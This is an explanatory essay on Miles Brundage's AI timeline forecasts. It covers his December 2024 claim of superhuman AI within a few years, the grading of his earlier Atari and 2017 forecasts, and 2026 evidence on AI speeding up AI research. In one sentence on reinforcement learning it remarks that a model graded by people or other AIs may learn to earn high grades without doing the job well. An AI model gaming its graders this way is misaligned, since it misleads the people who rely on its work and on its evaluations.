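# Miles Brundage's views on AI timelines and the pace of AI progress

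## Who is Miles Brundage, and what does he say about the pace of AI?

Miles Brundage researches AI policy, or how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence. He earned a doctorate in Human and Social Dimensions of Science and Technology at Arizona State University, did postdoctoral work at Oxford and worked at the US Department of Energy. In 2018 he joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. His *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* describes how he went from research scientist to Head of Policy Research and then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, a role in which he advised the executives and the board on how to prepare for more capable AI. His teams started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults, and drove its first system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. He announced his departure on 23 October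 2024 (Meyer, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, 2024). He now directs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit he cofounded in 2025 to promote independent audits of the leading AI companies. Kahn (2026) covered its public launch in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

Brundage published forecasts of AI progress as early as 2016, but his best-known statement is from December 2024, when he wrote that AI would almost certainly be better than people at nearly every kind of mental work within a few years.

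### The terms

AI timelines are estimates of when AI systems will reach given levels of ability. People who argue about timelines often have different events in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes six: the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, some impact on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, AI doing AI research without human involvement, visible takeover by AIs, and human extinction. When Brundage attaches dates to his claims, the claims are mostly about capabilities, and some are about economic effects.

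The most commonly discussed milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work. Researchers define that threshold differently.

Most of the systems at issue are language models, programs that produce text. In the December 2024 post *Time's Up for AI Policy*, Brundage explained how developers make one. They begin with a large artificial neural network, which is basically a very long list of adjustable numbers. The network repeatedly guesses what comes next in text from the internet, and the training process adjusts the numbers a little after each guess to improve later ones. Along the way, the model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Then people or other AI systems give feedback on the model's attempts at real tasks, and the training process adjusts the numbers again in response. This training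 by trial and error, in which a system changes according to how well its attempts score, is called reinforcement learning.

It works most directly where a computer can check the result, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests. Developers have used it to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Examples include OpenAI's o1 and o3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models often do better on hard problems if they can write a longer chain of steps, but each extra step uses computing power while the user waits. Researchers call this test-time compute, as opposed to the computing power used in training. It matters a good deal to forecasters because developers can now improve performance by using more computing power both in training and each time the model answers.

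### What he has said, and when

Brundage was once lukewarm about forecasting. In *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (Brundage, 2022), he told effective altruists, members of a movement concerned with doing the most good, that better AGI timelines would be less useful than they first appear. Many of the policies he favoured made sense regardless of exactly when AGI arrived.

By October 2024 he had changed his mind. In his post about leaving OpenAI, Brundage explained that most policymakers will not act unless they see a situation as urgent, so if it is urgent, somebody has to show that credibly. He therefore has a declared motive for talking about speed, which readers may want to keep in mind. He also said he was glad to be independent partly because people dismiss such warnings as "hype" when they come from industry.

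In the October post, Brundage was fairly cautious about dates. He wrote that AI capabilities are "improving very quickly" and that he expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks soon, by which he meant the "next few years at most". He also thought it likely that "in the coming years (not decades)" AI could bring enough growth for people to retire early at a high standard of living, assuming that policy distributed the gains fairly. Before that, he expected a period in which remote tasks would be easier to automate than others. His claim about early retirement is hedged ("likely" and "could") and concerns what the economy would make possible, not whether people will actually stop working.

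Two months later, Brundage had dropped most of his hedges. On the day in December 2024 when OpenAI announced o3, he wrote that AI exceeding human performance in "nearly every cognitive domain" was "almost certain to be built and deployed in the next few years". He thought the announcement made it clear that superhuman coding and mathematics were coming much sooner than many people had expected.

Judging by the October post, o3 more likely gave Brundage public evidence for something he already believed than changed his mind. He had written in that post that people inside the leading companies could see performance rising with the computing power used for answering as well as for training. In December he insisted that the companies had no secret insight and that the evidence was "now all in the open".

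The December post also gives a shorter time span for the developments that Brundage expected to lead to superhuman AI. Within "months to a small number of years at the very most", he expected much more reinforcement learning on language models, its combination with agents that operate a computer, far bigger datacentres, and growing automation of AI research itself. He still expected superhuman AI in "the next few years". He also wrote that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025, if not earlier.

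In February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Brundage wrote a post whose subtitle described R1 as the latest sign that "superhuman AI will be easier and cheaper to build than most people think". He added that nobody would monopolise it. Neither claim includes a new date for superhuman AI.

Since then, Brundage does not appear to have named a year, shortened the window or withdrawn it. His posts from the spring and early summer of 2025 are mainly about governance, for example whether an international inspection agency could work for AI. When AVERI launched in January 2026, he gave no forecast in *The Launch of AVERI*, but argued that people with very different views on the pace of AI progress could still agree on the need for audits. He made the case separately to readers who regard AI as a normal technology like electricity and to those who think it is something more dangerous. The institute's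 founding paper (Brundage, 2026), for which he was the corresponding author, starts from the milder premise that frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, is becoming critical infrastructure for society.

Summaries of his 2026 interviews do not report his views on the pace of AI. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) covers types of risk and the incentives for auditing. The summary of his April conversation with Rozenshtein in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) covers regulation, auditing and his reasons for leaving OpenAI. He may well have discussed pace in either interview, since summaries leave things out. Even if he did not, his silence would be weak evidence that his views have changed, because he is trying to build a coalition for auditing and has good reason not to bring up his timelines.

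### How long is "a few years"?

If "a few" years means three to five, counted from December 2024, Brundage's claim can fairly be judged between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. Reading "a few" as ten would be hard to reconcile with his demand for comprehensive regulation within about twelve months. His public bet with the AI critic Gary Marcus runs to the end of 2027, so it tests the claim only at the start of the three-to-five-year range.

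"The next few years" has to be counted from when Brundage wrote the sentence. If the count restarted each time someone quoted him, the forecast could never be proved wrong.

"Almost certain" is the stronger part of the claim. Brundage gave no number, but most readers would take it to mean a probability well above 90 percent. Someone who calls an event almost certain loses far more credibility if it doesn't happen than someone who gave it even odds.

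For comparison, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses defined milestones and probabilities. One milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the world's best researchers and have no AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that this would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They had revised their dates after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Another milestone, AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is much closer to Brundage's claim. The group put the chance of that by the end of 2027 at 35 to 65 percent, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't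 expect superintelligence in 2027*, who thinks it unlikely. These forecasters have very short timelines and were writing almost two years after Brundage, with more evidence, but they were less sure about 2027 than he was about his "few years", partly because his window is longer.

### What would have to happen?

Brundage doesn't specify which humans he means by "exceeds human performance." A system could beat the average adult at legal reasoning long before it beat a good barrister. His own examples were coding, mathematics, law and medicine. The average adult is a very low bar in fields like these, so he probably meant at least trained professionals, though it is unclear whether he meant the best of them. The word "cognitive" excludes physical work such as plumbing or nursing, and "nearly" allows for some exceptions without limiting how many.

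The AI must also be "deployed", so a company that built such a system but kept it in the laboratory would meet only half of the condition. He did not specify how widely it would have to be available.

Automating jobs is a separate matter. In the same December post, Brundage wrote of AI workers that could quickly pick up "nearly any job doable on a computer", but he called their availability "eventual" and gave no date. A set of hard questions can test legal reasoning, but a lawyer's job goes on for months, with clients who change their minds, colleagues who need chasing, and goals that nobody has written down, and a new hire has to learn the habits of the particular office. AI could surpass lawyers on the questions and still be poor at the job. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July of that year, covered both a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI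 and the trouble AI still had in running a business. The dated claim could come true while most office workers kept their jobs, at least for a time. Brundage does not expect the gap to last, since he also wrote that nothing doable on a computer is safe.

For the claim to hold on schedule, progress has to spread from fields where a computer can check the answer to fields where people disagree about what a good answer is. Tadepalli said that people with long timelines usually doubt this step. They can accept that AI will automate AI research and still doubt that it will master everything else, because that may require real-world data that is slow to collect. Tadepalli found such a bottleneck plausible but had not thought about it enough to take a firm position. Brundage thinks the path requires a great deal of work and experiment but no major new paradigm.

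Brundage's forecasts also depend on the supply of ideas, chips and energy. He was confident that the industry would not run short of them unless there was a war over AI or a catastrophe that led governments to crack down. If either happened, a missed date would be weak evidence about his judgment of the technology.

### Why he gives no date for AGI

The December forecast does not use the word AGI, and this looks deliberate. In October Brundage had called it "an overloaded phrase that implies more of a binary way of thinking" than makes sense, and said his team was working on a framework of "levels of AI" instead. Helen Toner made a related point in the first post of her new Substack, writing that experts use the term in such different ways that it tends to confuse. A single threshold fits badly with systems whose abilities are uneven. A model may be far better than people at mathematics and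 worse at managing a project, so there is no obvious day on which it becomes general. Brundage also sees no "human-level" ceiling at which progress would pause long enough to mark such a threshold.

This way of talking is probably more accurate, but it makes his claims harder to check, which he seems to know. Brundage conceded in December that such conclusions are difficult to demonstrate, "so I don't have an airtight argument". He expected the debate to go on "through and beyond the point of cross-domain superhuman AI", with people still disagreeing about whether it had arrived.

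Brundage does not contradict himself by being almost certain without a watertight argument, but a reader of the December post cannot retrace how he got from his evidence to that level of confidence. In October he had written that measurements of AI capabilities, and extrapolations from them, would be critical to showing that the situation was urgent. In the December post he relies mostly on videos, further reading and what he calls intuitions, along with advice to try AI systems regularly on really hard questions.

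Brundage expects fast progress, but not because he wants it. He sees large benefits in AI, and thinks freeing people from having to work for a living is one of the strongest arguments for building it. But when he left OpenAI, he wrote that no leading lab was ready for AGI and that the world wasn't ready either. He listed the ideal pace of progress as an open research question that deserved more careful discussion than accelerationists and campaigners for a pause shouting at each other. In December, he worried that the world was much more likely to run out of time to prepare than to run out of chips.

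## How accurate were his early forecasts, and what did he learn from them?

Before he joined OpenAI, Brundage graded his year-old predictions in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). He found that he did slightly better than someone who answers "50 percent" to every question, and that all his mistakes came from expecting too much too soon.

### What he wanted to measure

His method goes back to *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), a paper he wrote at Arizona State University. In it, he complained that people who argued about AI and jobs, or about machines that rapidly improve themselves, relied on theories of progress they rarely spelled out. Surveys mostly asked researchers when "human-level AI" would arrive. Brundage thought this question was too crude, because AI that falls well short of people in some respects can still put them out of work.

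He wanted researchers to record how well AI systems performed over time, record inputs such as hardware, and work out how performance depended on them. Faster chips let developers train larger networks on more data, finish the same task sooner, and run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. He cited an estimate by the researcher Katja Grace that, in several domains, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to performance as better hardware.

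Another input was human effort. Researchers invent the algorithms, so a model of progress needs to measure their work, such as by funding or research years adjusted for quality. People also tune systems to particular tasks, and a score represents more progress if the system needed less tuning to reach it.

Brundage also wanted to model how hard it is to combine abilities. Having one program that is good at language and another that is good at recognising objects doesn't mean anyone can build a single system to replace a customer service worker who needs both skills. He preferred to speak of "states of the art" in the plural because the best result on an ordinary computer is different from the best result on the world's largest cluster, a distinction that later caused problems for his own forecasts.

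The paper proposed a research programme and did not contain a working model. Almost five years later, the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) still found that few people had tried to build one. Some simple extrapolations existed by then, but the agenda also called for models with several inputs, like the one Brundage had proposed.

Brundage had also reviewed what made technology forecasts succeed. Short-term forecasts generally did better than long-term ones, and numerical forecasts did better than qualitative ones. In AI, forecasts based on explicit models did better than those based on intuition. The Atari forecasts he made next had most of these strengths. His December 2024 claim lacks them, since it covers several years, has no numerical measure and rests largely on intuition.

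### The Atari forecast of 2016

In the mid-2010s, researchers often tested reinforcement learning on several dozen old Atari video games. Points in one game mean nothing in another, so they converted each result to a human-normalised score:

score = 100 × (system's points − points from random play) / (human tester's points − points from random play)

Random play scores 0 percent, and a professional game tester scores 100 percent. If random play earns 100 points in a game and the tester earns 1,100, a system that earns 2,100 scores 200 percent.

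Researchers then took the median or mean across all the games. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reported a median of 128 percent and a mean of 551 percent across 57 games, and warned that the mean was unreliable because one game, Video Pinball, contributed so much to it. Researchers trained a separate copy of the same untrained system on each game, so these scores describe the learning method rather than a single system that could play them all.

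In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best scores so far and drew a straight line and an exponential curve through them. A month later he wrote that, if progress was fairly predictable, the best median would be around 190 to 250 percent by the end of the year. In January 2017 he reported that the results in two new papers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fell roughly at the bottom and the top of that range. He found this interesting because people often claimed nobody could predict progress in general AI.

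The success of Brundage's 2016 forecast depends on which results count. In his 2018 review, he put the best median score of 2016 at about 150 percent, or about 250 percent for systems tuned separately for each game. He excluded such tuning when he graded his 2017 forecasts, and under the same rule his 2016 forecast would have been too high.

He also searched all his old tweets for words such as "predict" and "expect", and found more forecasts than he remembered. He had given DeepMind's AlphaGo a 65 percent chance of beating the Go champion Lee Sedol in their March 2016 match, which it won. He had wrongly expected DeepMind to move on quickly from Atari to video games from around 2000. In January 2016 he had written that massive progress in AI within about ten years no longer seemed implausible to him. This turned out to be right, but it was a modest claim.

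### The forecasts for 2017

In January 2017 Brundage published a list of forecasts with a confidence level for each. The table gives his own verdicts from a year later. The last column shows the squared error used in the scoring below.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Brundage's verdict | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | True: a system called Ape-X reached 434% | 0.04 |
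| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | True: same result | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True: some means passed 1,500% | 0.16 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.0025 |
| Over 120% on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False: no system did so reliably | 0.49 |
| Mean and median over 120% in Labyrinth, DeepMind's 3D test environment | 60% | True: 165% and 133.5% | 0.16 |
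| "Really impressive" transfer learning (reusing skills from one task in another) | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Either of two named techniques helps with that | 60% | Not applicable | 0.36 |
| Speech recognition better than human on most benchmarks | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | True: AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0 | 0.01 |
| A top-three program in the annual StarCraft contest uses deep learning | 60% | False: the fourth-placed one did | 0.36 |
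| A system matches the 2016 algorithm A3C on Atari with 5% of the data | 70% | True: a system called Rainbow did | 0.09 |
| AI beats a StarCraft professional (by the end of 2018) | 50% | Too soon to tell | – |

Brundage had to use judgment in scoring several of his forecasts. On Montezuma's Revenge, one run of a 2016 system had already scored well over 120 percent, but its developers could not reproduce the result reliably, so he marked his forecast wrong. For transfer learning, he asked the researcher Sebastian Ruder, who saw significant progress but doubted that experts would agree on a single outstanding achievement.

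Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari research, helped with the games. He first thought Rainbow had needed 7 or 8 percent of A3C's data, which would have made the efficiency forecast false. He changed his answer after working out that A3C had probably used about a billion frames of play, not 320 million.

### Who won the StarCraft bet?

Brundage gave even odds that by the end of 2018 an AI system would beat a professional at StarCraft, a real-time strategy game in which players run an economy and an army with much of the map hidden from them. A blogger bet $100 that this wouldn't happen. According to Nintil's *A list of all my bets*, the two would settle in May 2019 so that a 2018 match made public later could still count.

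That is what happened. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December 2018. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* notes that DeepMind kept the match secret and that TLO was not playing his usual side. A week later AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's strongest players, by the same score. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced both results on 24 January.

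Scientific American reported that critics thought the matches were unfair. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute against MaNa's 390, but in short bursts it sometimes acted faster than either opponent. It could also read the details of every visible unit without moving a camera around the map, which human players have to do. MaNa later beat a version that had to use the camera, though that version had trained for only seven days. DeepMind attributed the original wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking.

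Nintil lists the bet as "Unclear" because both sides had implicitly assumed a fair match, and AlphaStar may have won through faster input. The forecast came true as Brundage published it, since an AI system beat a professional before the end of 2018 and he had set no conditions about speed or cameras.

His even odds also compare well with other people's expectations. Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional* drew 258 forecasters. Their median date was August 2019, and the site resolved the question as 24 January 2019. Marcus and Brundage left the verdict on their later bet, described in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, to a panel of judges.

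### How good is a score of 0.22?

Brundage graded the 2017 list with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. For each forecast, take the probability p that the forecaster stated and subtract the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25, because the error is always 0.5 and the score squares it. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

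The twelve squared errors in the table add up to 2.6825, and dividing by 12 gives the 0.22 that Brundage reported. But he appears to have included the forecast about the two transfer-learning techniques by mistake. He had said he would leave it out, since it could not come true once the main transfer-learning forecast had failed, yet the published sum has an extra term that matches it. Without that term, the total is 2.3225 over eleven forecasts, an average of 0.21, so he did slightly better than he reported. The result of the StarCraft bet doesn't change the total, because a 50 percent forecast adds 0.25 either way.

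Brundage warned that the score was hard to interpret, since nobody knew how predictable AI progress was and no one else had answered the same questions. His confidence levels add up to 7.75 expected successes out of eleven forecasts, and seven came true, so by this grading he was only slightly overconfident. Even if those levels had been exactly right, his expected score would have been about 0.19, which means much of his mediocre score comes from the modest confidence he expressed.

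Some of the forecasts were also easy. Brundage called the ones about human-level AI and AlphaGo "freebies", though the AlphaGo one only in retrospect. Without those two, his score is 0.26, about what he would have got by answering 50 percent every time.

Bellemare raised the more serious problem that Ape-X had reached its 434 percent with far more computing power than earlier systems. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018), the paper on Ape-X, lists 22.8 billion frames of play and 376 processor cores. An earlier system in the same comparison had used 200 million frames and a single graphics chip, and scored 172 percent. Bellemare told Brundage that such comparisons partly measure the resources available to researchers. If only results with similar computing power counted, he thought, the Atari score forecasts would all be false. The highest median score that Brundage knew of among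 those results was Rainbow's 223 percent.

Marking the three forecasts of median and mean Atari scores false raises their squared errors from 0.04, 0.16 and 0.16 to 0.64, 0.36 and 0.36. That adds 1 to the total, which becomes 3.3225. The average over the eleven forecasts is then 0.30, worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

Brundage's verdict is right for the forecasts as he wrote them, because he predicted the best score and set no limit on computing power. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do should also count progress that comes from bigger computers. But the result is much weaker evidence of how fast the learning methods were improving, and in his 2015 paper he had asked forecasters to treat hardware as a separate variable. The three successes are also less impressive than they seem, because a single Ape-X result settled both median forecasts.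 Under the Ape-X paper's other way of measuring, the median was 358 percent, outside the narrower forecast range.

### The lessons he drew

In all four of his clear failures, Brundage overestimated short-term progress. He attributed his errors about speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge to trusting a small number of experts who were optimistic about AI. He suspected that his social circle had contributed, because he spent much of his time with people who worried about AI's effects on society. Some of them worried because they thought the technology was moving fast. He therefore resolved to seek out sceptics.

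His forecasts had been better in areas he knew well, such as Atari, than in speech recognition, which he knew little about. Extending a numerical trend had also worked better than expert opinion, gut feeling or his sense of which research areas were "hot". A field may be hot because its problems are hard, which he thought was true of transfer learning. He remained impressed by "the power of simple extrapolations".

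The evidence for extrapolation is weaker than it looks because it comes largely from the Atari scores. If Bellemare's stricter comparison is the right one, the Atari forecasts failed too. A trend can continue because researchers spend much more on each new result, and a forecaster who looks only at the trend line will miss that.

Brundage did not think he should correct fully for his optimism, because some of his forecasts, such as a score "over 120 percent", had no upper limit, so he could not have underestimated progress on them. This reasonably explains why none of his errors were underestimates, but not why he made four overestimates, and he acknowledged that it could not account for all of them.

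He also thought that underestimating technical progress was more dangerous than overestimating it, so he preferred to err slightly on the high side. He thought most of what people should do if they expect rapid progress, such as doing more safety research or improving the social safety net, would be useful anyway. He acknowledged exceptions and said he would adjust "at least somewhat".

That argument supports preparing for fast progress, but it is a poor reason to assign it a higher probability. Someone who thinks an event has a 30 percent chance can say so and still prepare for it, as people do when they insure a house. Stating the true probability also gives the best expected Brier score. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. When a forecaster deliberately leans high, readers also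 don't know how much to subtract.

### What are forecasts for?

On 3 July 2022, when he had worked at OpenAI for about four years, Brundage published a post telling effective altruists that timeline research might be overrated. He thought such research had already achieved much of its purpose by showing that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and that people who still disagreed after the surveys, books and government reports were unlikely to be persuaded by slightly better ones. He didn't consider this disagreement a great problem, since governments can act without a consensus.

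Brundage also did not think more accurate timelines would change most decisions. Plans would differ if AGI were one year away rather than a hundred, but across a more reasonable range the same measures made sense, including better risk assessment, coordination between developers and serious regulation. For example, he and his colleagues at OpenAI had been highly confident that AI would get much better at generating language and images between 2020 and 2022, but this had not helped them prepare very much. People still had to study each system's abilities and risks, some of which he thought nobody could have anticipated.

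A commenter objected that the value of some very expensive projects does depend on when powerful AI arrives. If powerful AI is twice as likely to arrive within ten years, it can be worth spending twice as much on a project that pays off only in that case. Brundage partly agreed and said he would probably mention funding a preferred AI company as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the post.

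Brundage changed his mind about forecasting in October 2024 because he thought policymakers wait until a problem seems urgent before they act. He pointed to COVID, which came after many warnings about pandemics. The example supports his view, but it also suggests that credible warnings may fail to create urgency. He acknowledged this difficulty, writing that policy might still move slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous. He therefore planned to study how to communicate the pace of progress, and why some dangers come to seem urgent while others do not.

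## Why does he expect AI to surpass people within a few years?

In *Time's Up for AI Policy*, Brundage argued from the way AI systems learn, rather than extending a line through past scores as he had in his Atari forecasts. He argued that companies had found a fairly simple method that kept working, and that nothing was about to stop them from using much more of it.

### The argument

Brundage began with how far AI had come from systems that could not manage even small talk. Some companies took ideas from academia and bet heavily on training bigger neural networks. These networks turned out to be able to write, interpret images and work on problems in physics, law and medicine. He considers the ease and speed of this progress one of the most important discoveries in human history, and thinks most people still don't fully appreciate it.

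Brundage's central premise is that, with enough trial and error, AI can outperform people at any well-defined task, meaning one where success can be clearly checked. A model that only imitates the internet mostly learns what people already know how to write. Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, loosens that limit because it scores an attempt on whether it works, not on whether a person would have made it. Brundage wrote that this line of thinking had led to o3, and he took o3 as evidence that it worked for coding and mathematics.

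From there, he thought, hard work would bring the four developments he expected without any new paradigm: more reinforcement learning, computer-using agents, bigger datacentres and automated AI research. These reinforce one another. Agents extend reinforcement learning's trial and error from answering questions to completing tasks with software, datacentres supply the computing power for those attempts, and automated research speeds up the search for better methods.

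Finally, he thought only a war over AI or a crackdown after a catastrophe could get in the way. He thought energy might otherwise have run short, but trusted the Trump administration and Congress to prevent that.

This argument supports "eventually" better than "within a few years", because it doesn't specify how much trial and error is enough or how fast it will happen. For the pace, Brundage relied on what he had seen at OpenAI and on researchers and chief executives at the leading companies, who expected progress to continue or accelerate. He asked readers to trust him that this was not hype. He was relying on optimistic experts, and that kind of evidence had misled him in 2017.

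### Why he thinks it will be cheap

Brundage argued in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* (February 2025) that the recipe for superhuman AI comes down to "scale", meaning computing power and data worth millions to billions of dollars, and "skill", meaning dozens to hundreds of very good scientists and engineers.

At OpenAI he had repeatedly seen larger training runs improve both performance and performance per dollar. Training a model of the same size for longer costs more up front but produces a better model that costs no more to run. Competitors usually matched each advance within months, and within a few years at most. They often spent much less because they could use techniques other researchers had published. Over time, OpenAI cut the prices it charged developers by more than 90 percent.

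In an interview, *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025), Brundage said DeepSeek's R1 had followed OpenAI's o1 by about two months. He had spent months arguing with people who were sure that o1 relied on an elaborate search technique, when it was basically reinforcement learning. DeepSeek got similar results with a straightforward version of the same approach. He compared these models to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that could translate and summarise, though not reliably. He thought researchers once again had a big, simple idea that they had barely begun to scale up.

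Some commentators concluded from R1 that computing power no longer mattered much and that American export controls on chips were pointless. Brundage replied that if having fewer chips were an advantage, the United States should take chips away from its own companies. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. With more chips, a developer can train for longer, run more experiments and let a model make many attempts at each problem.

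He described test-time compute as "copying the smart thing", because an hour of Einstein's time is worth more than a minute. Even someone with the best possible model in its smallest possible form would want many copies, so that they could work on curing cancer and get help with homework at the same time.

Brundage developed this point in *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid*, a June 2025 post. By then users of some models could set an exact "thinking budget". Whether a system is "human-level" therefore depends partly on how much the user is willing to pay. The December forecast doesn't set a price, so it is also unclear whether a system that beats good lawyers at $1,000 a question but not at $1 would count.

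The R1 essay makes his timeline more robust, because if many teams can follow the recipe, one company's failure or caution won't delay superhuman AI by much. But R1 is better evidence of what it takes to catch up than of what it takes to go first, since DeepSeek already knew from o1 that the approach worked. Brundage himself said that DeepSeek could not jump straight from o1 to o3 as OpenAI had done, because it had far fewer chips.

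### From well-defined tasks to everything else

The weakest step in the argument is going from a premise about well-defined tasks to a conclusion about nearly every cognitive domain. When a company decides which market to enter, it may wait years for the result, it can't repeat the decision, and its managers may never agree on why it went well or badly. Decisions like this don't provide the score or the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

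Brundage covered the problem in half a sentence, conceding that some tasks may be "a bit easier to frame as reinforcement learning problems" than others. It may well be possible to close the gap. People or other AI systems can grade work that has no single right answer, as they already did when he was writing, although a model may then learn to get high grades without doing the job well. Techniques that o1 and R1 learned from mathematics and coding, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking the result, may also help with a legal argument. And if AI takes over much of AI research, it may find methods that need fewer attempts. But he did not make any of these arguments in the December post, and the evidence he cited from that day came from coding and mathematics, where his premise is most likely to hold.

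### How his four expectations turned out

Nearly two years later, reinforcement learning has produced the superhuman mathematics that Brundage wrote was coming much sooner than many people expected. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years and says the proof contains a completely new construction. The same month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had assumed in many other results. Lance Fortnow described the refutation, which came with a computer-checked proof, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

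Agents have also become part of ordinary work, at least in AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described researchers who used coding agents all day, often several at once. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

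The supply of chips has grown quickly too. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled every nine months since 2024.

The evidence on automated AI research is harder to read. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main public measure was AECI, an index that Anthropic uses to combine results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

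| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The result was higher than some specialists had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI forecasting, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

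A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out roughly how large. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. If c and a are the growth rates of the two, total progress is c + a. To double the total while c stays the same, algorithms have to improve at a rate of

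2(c + a) − c = 2a + c

which is 2 + c/a times their old rate. If compute used to contribute between half as much as algorithms and an equal amount, that comes to 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widened the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress varies with the square root of each. Speeding up progress 2 to 3 times with the same compute for experiments would then require labour to become 4 to 9 times as productive. She raised her estimate to about 10 times because the easiest improvements are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. She wrote that if the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

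The match with the staff's figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the square root is an assumption and outsiders can't check the self-reports. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

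This is close to what Brundage had predicted. He told Schneider in January 2025 that reasoning models were becoming useful enough for coding and research to create a feedback loop, but that this would not happen overnight and people were still "in the driver's seat". His December 2024 remark that the evidence was all in the open has proved less accurate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

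Evidence from Google is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, though the interview is more recent. Research automation has clearly begun, but it is much less certain that it has already doubled the pace of progress anywhere except Anthropic.

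### The gap between clean and messy work

METR's estimate for Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, so even if it is right, it is little evidence about the weakest step in Brundage's argument. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) looked at less tidy work and updated METR's "time horizon". This measure estimates the length of task that models can complete, based on how long the task takes people. In the original plot, that length doubled every four months.

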